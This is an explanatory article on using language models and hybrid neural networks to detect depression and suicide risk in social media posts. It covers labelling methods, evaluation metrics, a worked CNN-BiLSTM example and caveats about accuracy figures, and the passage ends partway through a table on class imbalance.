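# Detecting depression and suicide risk in social media posts: what language models can and cannot read

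## What do these systems look for, and who decides which posts count as cases?

Detecting depression and suicide risk in social media posts is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program takes in a person's posts, from a single one to several years' worth, and estimates whether the writer is depressed or whether a post expresses thoughts of suicide. Most of the research uses English-language posts from Twitter (now X) and Reddit, a site of topic forums where people write under invented names. The program learns from examples that someone has already marked as cases or non-cases, so its criteria for a case can be no better than those used to mark the examples.

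A reader who is in distress, or worried about someone else, can call a local crisis line, or emergency services if the danger is immediate.

Researchers turned to posts because many people who are ill never reach a clinic. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Depression*, about 280 million people had depression in 2019, and more than 75% of people with mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries receive no treatment. The version on WHO's Knowledge Action Portal lists social stigma and a shortage of trained staff among the barriers. The United States has a shortage too, with nearly 124 million people living in areas with too few mental health providers, according to a figure cited in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018).

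Five decades of suicide research had produced predictions only slightly better than chance, according to Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts*, which left room for new methods. Posts offer evidence that surveys lack, since people write them during the day and do not have to recall their mood months later. But *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) points out that such data may reflect only people who are willing to discuss their mental health in public, on platforms whose users are often young.

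### Depression, ideation and behaviour

WHO describes a depressive episode as low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest, for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Other symptoms may include poor sleep, changed appetite, tiredness, feelings of low worth and thoughts about dying. The illness differs from ordinary unhappiness in how long it lasts, which a single post seldom shows. "Cried all the way home, what is the point of any of it" (an invented example) could come from someone in a depressive episode or someone having a bad day.

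Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan. Writers may state it outright (explicit ideation) or convey it through metaphor, irony or hints (implicit ideation). Suicidal behaviour means suicide attempts and preparations for them. Depression raises the risk of suicide, but a person can be depressed without any thought of suicide, so a program that detects depression does not necessarily detect suicidal ideation, or vice versa.

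Clinicians have a standard instrument for keeping ideation and behaviour apart, the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), and many of the people who label posts for research borrow its grades. The review *Instruments to assess suicide risk* describes its four sections and 18 items. The opening section grades the severity of ideation from 1 to 5:

1. a wish to be dead
2. active but non-specific suicidal thoughts
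3. thoughts that extend to a method
4. intent to act
5. intent together with a plan

The other sections cover the intensity of the thoughts (how often they come and how well the person can control them), behaviour, and the medical seriousness of any attempt. The upper grades of ideation matter most. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), which tested the instrument, found that among adolescents, a history of ideation with intent predicted a risk of a later attempt four times as great as the risk predicted by current ideation or a raised depression score. A clinician can ask about the worst point in a person's life, but someone who applies the same grades to a post has only what the writer chose to include.

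Screening and diagnosis are also different. There is no reliable laboratory test for depression, so a clinician diagnoses it by interviewing the patient, sometimes hearing from relatives, and comparing the symptoms with the criteria in a manual, either the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5) or the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11). Screening quickly checks many people to find those who ought to have that interview, and it tolerates errors that a diagnosis should not. Shing and colleagues also distinguish screening, which looks for risk in people nobody was yet worried about, from risk assessment, which grades the danger for someone already thought to be at risk. By this distinction, a program that scans everyday posts is screening, and one that sorts the posts in a crisis forum is assessing risk.

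### Posts, people and the counting of errors

These systems classify either a single text (post-level detection) or a person, by combining many of their texts, often hundreds (user-level detection). *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018. Of these, 47 made predictions about users and 25 about posts, from which the researchers then inferred the writer's mental state.

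To build such a program, researchers split their labelled examples in two. The program adjusts itself on the training set until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then run it on the test set, which it has not seen, and count how often its answers agree with the labels there. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 100 are cases (the numbers are invented):

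| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 of 170, or 47%, so that more than half of the flagged posts are false alarms. The F1 score folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

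F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.59

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a program cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 89% in this example, but a program that never flagged anyone would reach 90%.

All of these figures take the row headings for granted. "Cases" are the posts that somebody labelled as cases.

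### Where the labels come from

A label should represent what the researcher wants to predict, a property called construct validity. Labels for posts rarely do this directly, and most studies use a proxy label that stands in for a clinical finding. Five kinds of proxy are common. Many studies combine two, but Chancellor and De Choudhury found that 33 of the 75 studies they reviewed accepted the initial proxy without further checks.

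**Forum membership.** The simplest way to label a post is by the forum it appeared in. In *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025), the SINAI team labelled 1,782 posts from Reddit's depression forum as 1 and 975 posts from an advice forum for teenagers and from keyword searches as 0. This method takes little labour and yields plenty of data, which helps to explain why 27 of the 36 classification studies in the scoping review *Studies of Depression and Anxiety Using Reddit as a Data Source* drew on mental health forums. However, the label shows only where someone posted and doesn't establish anything about their health. For example, SuicideWatch, Reddit's peer-support forum for people with suicidal thoughts, also invites people who are worried about somebody else.

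In the self-reported diagnosis method, researchers search for people who have written something like "I was diagnosed with depression". *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues, 2025) found this method in 20 of 59 new English-language datasets, more than any other. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (Yates, Cohan and Goharian, 2017) introduced the best-known example, the Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD). The researchers searched a decade of Reddit for diagnosis statements and kept only users with at least 100 earlier posts. Three lay annotators then read each statement to weed out hypotheticals, negations and quotations from other people, and a user stayed in if two of the three accepted the statement.

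Yates and colleagues chose as controls only people who had never posted in a mental health forum or used a term related to mental health. They matched each diagnosed user with about twelve controls who used similar forums and posted about as often. They also deleted the diagnosed users' posts on mental health, so that a program could not succeed by spotting the word "depression". The final dataset had 9,210 diagnosed users and 107,274 controls.

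Nobody can check that the diagnoses people announce in their posts are real, as Yates and colleagues acknowledge. The controls are uncertain too, because a person who has never mentioned depression may still have it. And people who announce a diagnosis may differ from those who keep theirs private or were never diagnosed.

**Annotators.** People can instead read the posts and judge them. Shing and colleagues gave four specialists in suicide risk the SuicideWatch posts of 245 users and asked them to rate each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. Two specialists followed detailed instructions that covered the writer's thoughts, feelings, practical preparations and circumstances; the other two relied on their training. The specialists' agreement averaged 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Paid online workers with the detailed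 instructions reached 0.55. The workers mostly erred towards caution. Of the 115 users whom the specialists together judged to be at moderate risk, the workers rated 51 as severe.

The specialists' consensus put 36 of the 245 people at no risk, although all 36 had posted in a suicide forum. Trained readers can therefore make distinctions that forum membership misses. Their agreement shows that the text gives several competent people the same impression, but that impression could still be wrong about the writer, and none of the four specialists could ask a follow-up question.

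**Questionnaires.** Researchers can also ask the people who wrote the posts to fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks and a top score of 27. The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) has 21 items and a top score of 63. *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013) used the 20-item CES-D. Of the 1,583 online workers who completed the survey, 637 agreed to share their Twitter accounts, and 476 remained after the researchers removed careless answers and people whose history did not fit the design. The researchers counted the 171 who scored above 22 as depressed. The conventional cut-off of 16 is lower and tends to produce many false positives.

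Unlike reading posts, a questionnaire measures symptoms on a validated scale. But it is still a screening tool, and its answers depend on people's memory and on how they want to appear. Few people are willing to take part. Bucur and colleagues found that only six of 59 collections used questionnaires.

**Clinical records.** Medical records, used with the patient's consent, provide the strongest link to a diagnosis. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* describes a study of 999 patients who let researchers connect their Facebook posts, about 20 million words, with their records. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* summarises another study, of 683 people, in which Facebook posts predicted a recorded depression diagnosis with a modest AUC of 0.72. The AUC is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen case above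 a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Medical records show that a clinician made a diagnosis, and usually when. They don't show illness that no clinician saw, so they leave out the people researchers hoped to reach through posts. Few studies use them; Chancellor and De Choudhury found one among 75 that took its labels from diagnostic codes.

### From word counts to language models

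Researchers were looking for signs of depression in people's writing before they turned to social media. In 2004 Stephanie Rude and colleagues compared essays by college students with and without depression, using software that counts words in categories such as negative emotion. De Choudhury and colleagues later applied this approach to Twitter, using nearly 200 measures of language and behaviour. The depressed users in their sample posted less, expressed more negative emotion and focused more on themselves. The researchers also measured how far each person's posting shifted into the night. Their program predicted depression before its reported onset with 70% accuracy. The differences in wording can be slight. *Depression Detection on Reddit With an Emotion-Based Attention Network* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reported that negative emotion words made up 6.7% of the depression-related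 posts in its Reddit dataset and 4.85% of the others.

Shared datasets let research groups test their programs on the same material. The eRisk competition, which began in 2017, scores programs on correctness and penalizes late alerts. In 2026 it supplied whole conversation threads (*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, 2026). The RSDD dataset also appeared in 2017. More recent datasets follow people over time. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, 2025), for example, contains 15,000 annotated posts in the order each user wrote them. New data has become harder to gather since Twitter and Reddit restricted automated access, so researchers continue to use the older datasets, along with any errors in their labels.

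Neural networks replaced hand-picked word lists at about the same time. Yates and colleagues used a convolutional network, which learns for itself which short word patterns matter. Others used recurrent networks, which process words in order, and then combined the two types. In its history of the field, *Mining Suicidal Ideation in Chinese Social Media* (Meng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early hybrid network detected suicidal ideation with 81% accuracy, better than either component alone. Later versions added attention, which gives some words more weight than others. Researchers then turned to large language models, general-purpose text models that can classify a post from written instructions. By 2026, one eRisk task no longer supplied posts. In *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026), a competing team used language models to interview 20 simulated people, in conversations averaging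 11.5 messages, and to estimate each one's BDI-II score from the replies.

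## How does a hybrid network turn a post into a risk score?

Researchers were still building new hybrid networks in 2025 and 2026, well after large language models had arrived. Such a network passes a post through a chain of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another, until a single number is left. Bhuiyan, Kamarudin and Ismail (2025), in *Enhanced Suicidal Ideation Detection from Social Media Using a CNN-BiLSTM Hybrid Model*, describe a typical one. They trained it on 232,074 Reddit posts, half of them labelled suicidal, and it gives each new post a score between 0 and 1. An invented post will serve as the example at every step:

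> I'm so tired of pretending. I don't want to be here anymore, but my sister needs me.

### From a post to a grid of numbers

The program first cleans the text. It puts everything in lower case, strips out punctuation and symbols, and splits the remainder into words. It then drops stop words, common words such as "and" or "is" that add little meaning, and cuts the others down to their stems, so that "running" and "run" count as the same word. Bhuiyan and colleagues do not list the stop words they dropped. Novitasari, Soeleman and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media using Optimized CNN-BiLSTM Architecture*, worked with the same posts and used the English list in NLTK, a popular programming library. With that list and a standard stemmer, the 17 words of the example shrink to eight stems:

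im, tire, pretend, dont, want, anymor, sister, need

The negation in "don't" survives only because the program removes apostrophes before it removes stop words. The NLTK stop-word list includes "don't" but not "dont". "But" is deleted in either order, and with it the writer's turn from despair to the sister. Bhuiyan and colleagues use a sentence that trails off after "but" to show why a model needs the whole sequence, yet a standard stop-word list would delete that word before the text reached the model.

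The program then numbers the 2,000 most frequent words in the collection and ignores the rest, including misspellings and rare slang. Novitasari and colleagues keep 5,000 words and replace all others with a single "unknown" marker.

The network needs inputs of equal length, which Bhuiyan and colleagues set at 100 words. The eight-word example gets 92 zeros in front, and a post of more than 100 words is cut to 100. Novitasari and colleagues put the zeros at the end. They say they chose their settings to protect the ends of posts, but they also cut long posts at the end, where a writer may say what is wrong.

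The last step of preparation replaces each word with a word embedding, a list of 100 numbers. The embeddings come from Word2Vec, which slides a window along the text and learns to predict a word from its neighbours, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. The post is now a grid with 100 rows, one per word, and 100 columns.

### Filters for short phrases

A filter is a small grid of weights, which are numbers that the network adjusts during training. The convolutional layer lays the filter over the first five words, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along by one word and does the same again:

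zᵢ = ReLU(w₁·xᵢ + w₂·xᵢ₊₁ + w₃·xᵢ₊₂ + w₄·xᵢ₊₃ + w₅·xᵢ₊₄ + b)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the word at position i, and w₁ to w₅ are the filter's weights, with 100 numbers for each of the five words it covers. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The constant b is the bias, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into 0. The result zᵢ is large when the five words fit the filter's pattern.

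Suppose a filter covers two words instead of five, and each embedding has two numbers instead of 100. The embeddings are pretend (0.1, 0.3), dont (0.9, 0.1), want (0.2, 0.8), anymor (0.7, 0.5) and sister (0.1, 0.2). The filter's weights are (1.0, −0.5) for the first word and (−0.5, 1.0) for the second, and its bias is −0.2. For "dont want", the first word contributes 1.0 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85 and the second −0.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.70. With the bias, the total is 1.35.

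| Words under the filter | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| pretend dont | −0.60 | 0 |
| dont want | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| want anymor | −0.25 | 0 |
| anymor sister | 0.40 | 0.40 |

This filter detects "dont want". It would give 0 for "want dont", because each position in the filter has its own weights, and it would also respond to "never wish" if those words had similar embeddings. Training sets the weights of all 128 filters in the model, so nobody chooses the phrases they detect. Each filter produces 96 values, one for every run of five words in the 100-word input.

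Max-pooling then shortens the result by keeping only the largest value in each group of neighbours. Bhuiyan and colleagues do not give the group size. With groups of two, the toy results 0, 1.35, 0 and 0.40 become 1.35 and 0.40, and the 96 positions become 48. This keeps the strongest matches but loses some precision about where they occur in the text, since each of the 48 positions now covers six words.

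### Word order and negation

A filter cannot connect words that lie further apart than its width. Meng and colleagues give this as a weakness of purely convolutional models, since some posts show their meaning only across a longer stretch of text. The recurrent layer is there to make such connections. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which goes through the 48 positions in order and carries two lists of numbers along: a memory, cₜ, and an output, hₜ. At each position t it calculates:

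| Part | Formula | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | How much of the old memory to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | How much new content to add |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | How much of the memory to pass on |
| New content | uₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | What the current position offers |
| Memory | cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ uₜ | |
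| Output | hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ) | |

In these formulas, xₜ holds the 128 pooled filter values at position t, and hₜ₋₁ is the output from the previous position. The Ws and Us are grids of weights, and the bs are biases. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

If one entry in the LSTM's memory is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is −0.6, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.42. The forget gate keeps 90% of the old value. With a forget gate of 0.1, the entry would become −0.22, and the earlier words would have little effect on it. In older recurrent networks, the training signal faded as it passed back through many steps to the early words, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. The signal lasts longer in an LSTM because the network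 adds to its memory instead of rewriting it at every step.

A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards, and joins their outputs at each position. In a second invented post, "I thought I wanted to disappear, but that was last year", the forward LSTM reaches "disappear" before reading the ending, while the backward one has already processed "last year". Bhuiyan and colleagues use 64 units in this layer, which gives 128 numbers per position if each direction has 64.

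This design lets the network handle negation and changes of tense, but only if the training labels depend on these distinctions. When posts are labeled by the forum they came from, a SuicideWatch post about last year's crisis still counts as suicidal, and the network would learn to ignore the difference between a past crisis and a current one.

### Attention

Bhuiyan and colleagues do not print the formula by which their attention layer weights each position. Renjith, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *An ensemble deep learning technique for detecting suicidal ideation from posts*, give a simple version:

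eₜ = tanh(w·hₜ + b)

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The score eₜ depends on the BiLSTM output hₜ at that position, a list of learned weights w and a bias b. The second formula, softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total over all positions k. The resulting weights αₜ are positive and add to 1. Many models then combine the outputs into one list, s = Σₜ αₜhₜ, as *SleepDepNet* does to estimate sleep quality and depression risk from posts.

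For a toy example, treat four words as four positions, give each output two numbers, and let w be (1.0, 0.5) and b be 0:

| Word | Output hₜ | w·hₜ | Score eₜ | Weight αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tire | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| dont | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| want | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| sister | (−0.7, −0.2) | −0.8 | −0.66 | 0.08 |

The weighted sum is (0.58, 0.37), while a plain average would be (0.33, 0.25). The word "sister" lowers the result much less than it would if all the words had equal weight. A clinician might have asked about the sister first, as a possible reason for living.

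This kind of attention can emphasize a position only gently, because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1. No position can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, and no single position out of 48 can receive more than 14% of the total. The limit affects short posts more. The eight words of the example reach only four of the 48 positions, and zeros fill the other 44. Unless the program masks this padding, those four positions together can receive at most about 40% of the weight, although later layers can partly make up for this. *An attention-based CNN-BiLSTM model for depression detection on social media text* (Thekkekara, Yongchareon and Liesaputra, 2024) uses a formula without this limit, which multiplies the result of the tanh by a learned "context vector".

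The weights are also easy to over-interpret. Thekkekara and colleagues run three rounds of convolution and pooling, which reduce 250 words to seven positions. Based on their published layer sizes, each position draws on 79 neighbouring words. They still present a heat map in which single words such as "I", "me" and "fire" rank highly, but seven weights alone cannot provide that much detail.

### The final score

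Bhuiyan and colleagues follow attention with a flattening layer, which lays a grid out as one long list. This suggests that they keep the weighted positions side by side, as Renjith and colleagues do, and do not add them up. A dense layer, in which every input connects to every output, condenses the list v to 64 numbers, and the output layer turns those into one:

d = ReLU(Wv + b)

p = σ(w·d + b′), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

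W and w are weights again, and b and b′ are biases. If w·d + b′ is 1.2 for the example post, p is 0.77. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the program flags the post.

During training a dropout layer switches off a random half of the 64 numbers each time, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. The network begins with arbitrary weights, and training improves them by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the score was. For a yes-or-no label the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

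L = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a suicidal post and 0 for any other, and ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.77, the loss is 0.26 if the label is 1 and 1.46 if it is 0. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. The adjustment to the final layer is proportional to p − y, so a confident mistake changes the network far more than a nearly correct answer.

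A score of 0.77 estimates how likely such a post was to carry the suicidal label in a collection where half the posts did, not how likely the writer is to be suicidal. Researchers disagree on what that label covered. Bhuiyan and colleagues say the suicidal half came from the SuicideWatch and depression forums and the rest from a forum for teenagers. Novitasari and colleagues, using the same collection, count posts from the depression forum as non-suicidal.

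### A small model

The figures below are estimates of the number of parameters (weights and biases) in the network, based on its layer sizes. They assume pooling in groups of two and the flattened list just described.

| Layer | Output for one post | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 100 × 100 | 200,000 |
| Convolution | 96 × 128 | 64,128 |
| Max-pooling | 48 × 128 | 0 |
| BiLSTM | 48 × 128 | 98,816 |
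| Attention | 48 × 128 | 176 |
| Dense | 64 | 393,280 |
| Output | 1 | 65 |
| Total | | about 756,000 |

If the attention layer summed over the positions instead, the dense layer would need only 8,256 parameters and the network's total would fall to about 371,000. Thekkekara and colleagues' model has about 5.5 million parameters, but 5 million of those are embeddings for a 50,000-word vocabulary.

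The smaller version of BERT, a general language model that researchers often adapt to this task, has 110 million parameters, according to Balakrishnan's *Online suicide ideation detection (OnSIDe)* (2025). That is about 145 times as many as the hybrid network has. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, more than 200,000 times as many as the hybrid network. The hybrid network is quick to train and run, but it relies only on one collection of posts and 2,000 words.

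### The fine-tuned version

Bhuiyan and colleagues also trained an improved version of the model, with the same layers but different training settings. They call it fine-tuned, although the term usually means further training of an existing model. Most of the new settings are meant to prevent overfitting, where a network memorises its training posts and then does poorly on new ones.

The first change is an L2 penalty on the convolutional, BiLSTM and dense layers. It adds 0.01 times the sum of their squared weights to the loss. A weight of 3 adds 0.09 and a weight of 0.3 adds only 0.0009, so training favors spreading the evidence over many moderate weights rather than relying on a few large ones.

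They also added batch normalisation after the attention layer. The network processes posts in batches of 512. For each number in the layer's output, the program subtracts the batch's average and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a scale and a shift learned in training. This keeps the next layer's inputs in a steady range while the earlier layers are still changing.

The remaining changes concern how long and how fast the network trains. Training lasts at most 40 passes through the data. Early stopping ends it sooner if the loss on a separate validation set goes several passes without improving, and restores the best weights. The paper gives this waiting time as five passes in one place and four in another. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, is 0.0001. With 80% of the posts in the training set, each pass makes about 363 adjustments.

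Accuracy rose from 92.81% to 94.29%. The changes were made together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The network still overfit somewhat, classifying 98.54% of its training posts correctly but only 94.46% of the validation posts. Overfitting began early in Novitasari and colleagues' network, where the validation loss started to rise after the second pass through the training data. Early stopping halted training at the fifth pass and restored the weights from the second. Their network had no attention layer, but it used a dropout of 0.6 and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value whenever progress stalled.

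### How much each layer adds

Papers on hybrid networks usually assign each layer a distinct job, but in two studies that tested this, removing the convolutional layer barely changed accuracy. Novitasari and colleagues reached 94.96% with the layer and 94.81% with a BiLSTM alone, a difference of about 70 posts in a test set of 46,000. Woldegiorgis, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, found an even smaller difference using 5,428 posts in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, with 81.45% accuracy with the convolution and 81.4% without it.

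Researchers also disagree on whether reading a post in both directions helps. The review *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* concludes that BiLSTMs outperform one-directional LSTMs, but Thekkekara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. Adding a BiLSTM to a convolutional network also made no significant difference in their tests. Adding attention on top of both raised accuracy from 95.47% to 96.71%, but a BiLSTM with attention and no convolution did slightly worse than a plain BiLSTM.

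The most likely reason for such small gains is that most posts in these collections contain telling words or short phrases that any of the layers can pick up. Word order and connections between distant words would then matter in too few cases to change the average much.

### Other arrangements of the same parts

Renjith and colleagues put the layers in a different order, with the LSTM first, then attention, then convolution. They reason that a filter applied first may discard a pattern whose importance is clear only from the wider context, so the filters should work on text in which the important parts already stand out. The attention layer must therefore keep the positions separate instead of summing them, so that the filters have a sequence to slide along. The model uses three filters, each eight words wide, and ends with a softmax over four levels of risk instead of a single score. It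 reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the same network without attention.

The way the posts were labeled weakens that comparison. The original labels graded users, so the researchers made labels for posts by weighting common words with a formula based on word frequency and setting thresholds on each post's total. The network was therefore largely learning to reproduce a weighted word count, and doing that well is little evidence that it can use context.

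Renjith and colleagues also go a step further, from posts to a person. Their program scores a user's ten latest posts and takes an average that favours the newest:

y = (x₀ + 0.231x₁ + 0.231²x₂ + …) / (1 + 0.231 + 0.231² + …)

Here x₀ is the level of the newest post, x₁ that of the one before, and so on. Suppose the levels run from 0 (no risk) to 3 (severe), and someone writes one severe post followed by two ordinary ones. The average over those three posts is 0.12, which is close to no risk. A clinician would ask about the worst point, but the formula gives it almost no weight after two more posts.

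Another variation replaces the LSTM with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has two gates and no separate memory. One gate, zₜ, decides how far to replace the old output with new content ũₜ:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ∘ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ∘ ũₜ

A GRU needs about a quarter fewer parameters than an LSTM of the same size. In *Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Text with Interpretable Deep Learning*, Bhuiyan, Kamarudin and Ismail (2025) combined a bidirectional GRU of 128 units with 128 convolutional filters, pooling in groups of two, and attention. They used the same Reddit collection as for their CNN-BiLSTM, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the two models' accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. Thekkekara and colleagues found the GRU clearly worse than the LSTM and suggested that LSTMs remember longer sequences. That explanation is doubtful if pooling had already cut the sequence to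 seven positions, as it did in their full model.

The most important variation is in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Word2Vec gives a word the same list wherever it occurs, so "dead" starts out the same in "my phone is dead" and "I feel dead inside", and later layers must distinguish the two meanings. BERT produces a new list for each occurrence, based on the rest of the text. Balakrishnan passes these lists to a convolutional layer with filters three, four and five words wide. This combination reached 93.25% accuracy on Reddit posts, compared with 90.5% for BERT alone and 90% for a convolutional network with Word2Vec.

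Bouktif (2025), in *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19*, runs the parts side by side. A convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT each turn the post into a list of numbers, the program joins the three lists end to end, and a softmax layer makes the decision:

y = softmax(W[CNN(X); LSTM(X); BERT(X)] + b)

X is the post, and the semicolons mark where the lists join. The parts are combined because they are meant to make different mistakes. The convolutional network correctly flagged phrases such as "I feel hopeless", and the LSTM followed a post that moved from "Things have been tough lately" to "I can't see a way out". The full combination scored 93.65%, but BERT with the convolutional network alone scored 64%, below the 86% of the same network with Word2Vec. With just 3,154 posts to learn from, results this erratic probably reflect how well each training run happened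 to go. One of the errors attributed to the convolutional network is also questionable, because most people who saw only the words "I just need a break" would also have classed them as non-suicidal.

### Self-attention in a transformer

BERT and the GPT models are transformers, networks built around self-attention. The name suggests the attention layer of a hybrid network, and Renjith and colleagues do call theirs a self-attention layer, but the two calculations differ. In the hybrid network, each position gets a score that depends on its own output alone. In a transformer, every word is compared with the others:

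Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the layer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ (K with its rows and columns swapped) gives a score for how well each word's query matches each word's key. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns them into weights. Each word's new list of numbers is a weighted average of all the words' values.

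In the example post, "want" can therefore draw directly on "dont" or "sister", however many words lie between them. An LSTM would have to carry the information through every position in between. A transformer also repeats the calculation many times. The version of BERT that Balakrishnan used has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel sets of weights called heads. For a text of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), it calculates about 9.4 million attention weights, while the hybrid network calculates 48. The GPT models use the same mechanism, but each word can draw only on itself and the words before it.

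Self-attention can only use the words it receives. Balakrishnan and Bouktif both removed stop words before passing posts to BERT, a practice carried over from older models, so the "but" in the example would probably never have reached the self-attention layer, which is the one best suited to interpreting it.

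## How accurate are these models, and what does the figure measure?

Hybrid networks classify about 94% or 95% of posts correctly on the Reddit collection of 232,074 posts. Bhuiyan and colleagues held back a tenth of the posts, about 23,200, for testing, and their better network got 94.29% of them right. Its recall was 94.00% and its precision 94.58%, so it missed roughly 700 suicidal posts and raised roughly 630 false alarms. Half of the test posts were suicidal. Such posts are rare among ordinary users, so a much larger share of the flags there would be false.

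The network's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.9851, which is the chance that it scores a random case above a random non-case. The curve plots recall against the share of non-cases flagged as the cut-off moves from 1 down to 0. Suppose three cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The case has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Bhuiyan and colleagues' figure means that the network puts about 15 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off or on how common cases are, so it cannot show how many of a program's flags will be false.

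### Hybrid networks against simpler programs

Aldhyani, Alsubari and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Analyzing Suicidal Ideation on Social Media Using Deep Learning*, trained a CNN-BiLSTM without attention on the same posts and compared it with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost worked from word counts, weighted so that rarer words matter more. The CNN-BiLSTM reached 95% accuracy and XGBoost 91.5%. The 95% seems to be rounded up, since the recall and specificity in the paper average 94.6%. Even so, the CNN-BiLSTM classified about 1,450 more of the 46,415 test posts correctly than XGBoost did, making over a third fewer errors.

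The kind of error matters too. Aldhyani and colleagues define a true positive as a correctly classified *non-suicidal* post, which swaps the usual meanings of recall and specificity. If they kept to that definition, XGBoost found almost as many of the suicidal posts as the hybrid network (93.8% against 94.3%), and was less accurate overall mainly because it wrongly flagged 10.9% of the non-suicidal posts, compared with the network's 5.1%.

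The order reversed when both programs used scores from LIWC, software that measures how much of a text falls into categories such as anxiety or social life. XGBoost reached 86.9% and the hybrid network 84.5%. Category scores have no word order, so the hybrid's convolutional and recurrent layers probably had little sequence information to use.

Neural networks keep their advantage on raw text across the wider literature. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, pooled 67 studies of depression detection published between 2022 and 2025. After they adjusted for differences in task, platform, sample size and type of label, neural networks, including transformers and hybrids, were about five percentage points more accurate than traditional methods. This is good evidence that the networks match the labels better.

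The differences among the neural networks are smaller. Woldegiorgis and colleagues tested several on Amharic posts that experts had labelled by hand. A convolutional network alone scored 80.69%, a majority vote among five networks scored 83.23%, and the CNN-BiLSTM fell in between. It is unclear exactly how they calculated these scores, because their precision, recall and accuracy fit a test set in which about half the posts are suicidal, but only 37% of the posts in the full collection are.

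### Accuracy when most people are not depressed

Thekkekara and colleagues reported a higher accuracy, 96.71%, for their CNN-BiLSTM with attention. They used the eRisk 2017 collection, which holds the posts of 135 depressed users and 752 others. A program that ignored every post and always answered "not depressed" would also do well on this material:

| What is counted | Not depressed | Total | Accuracy of always answering "not depressed" |
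|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 752 | 887 | 84.8% |
| Users in the competition's test part | 349 | 401 | 87.0% |
| Posts in the competition's training part | 264,172 | 295,023 | 89.5% |

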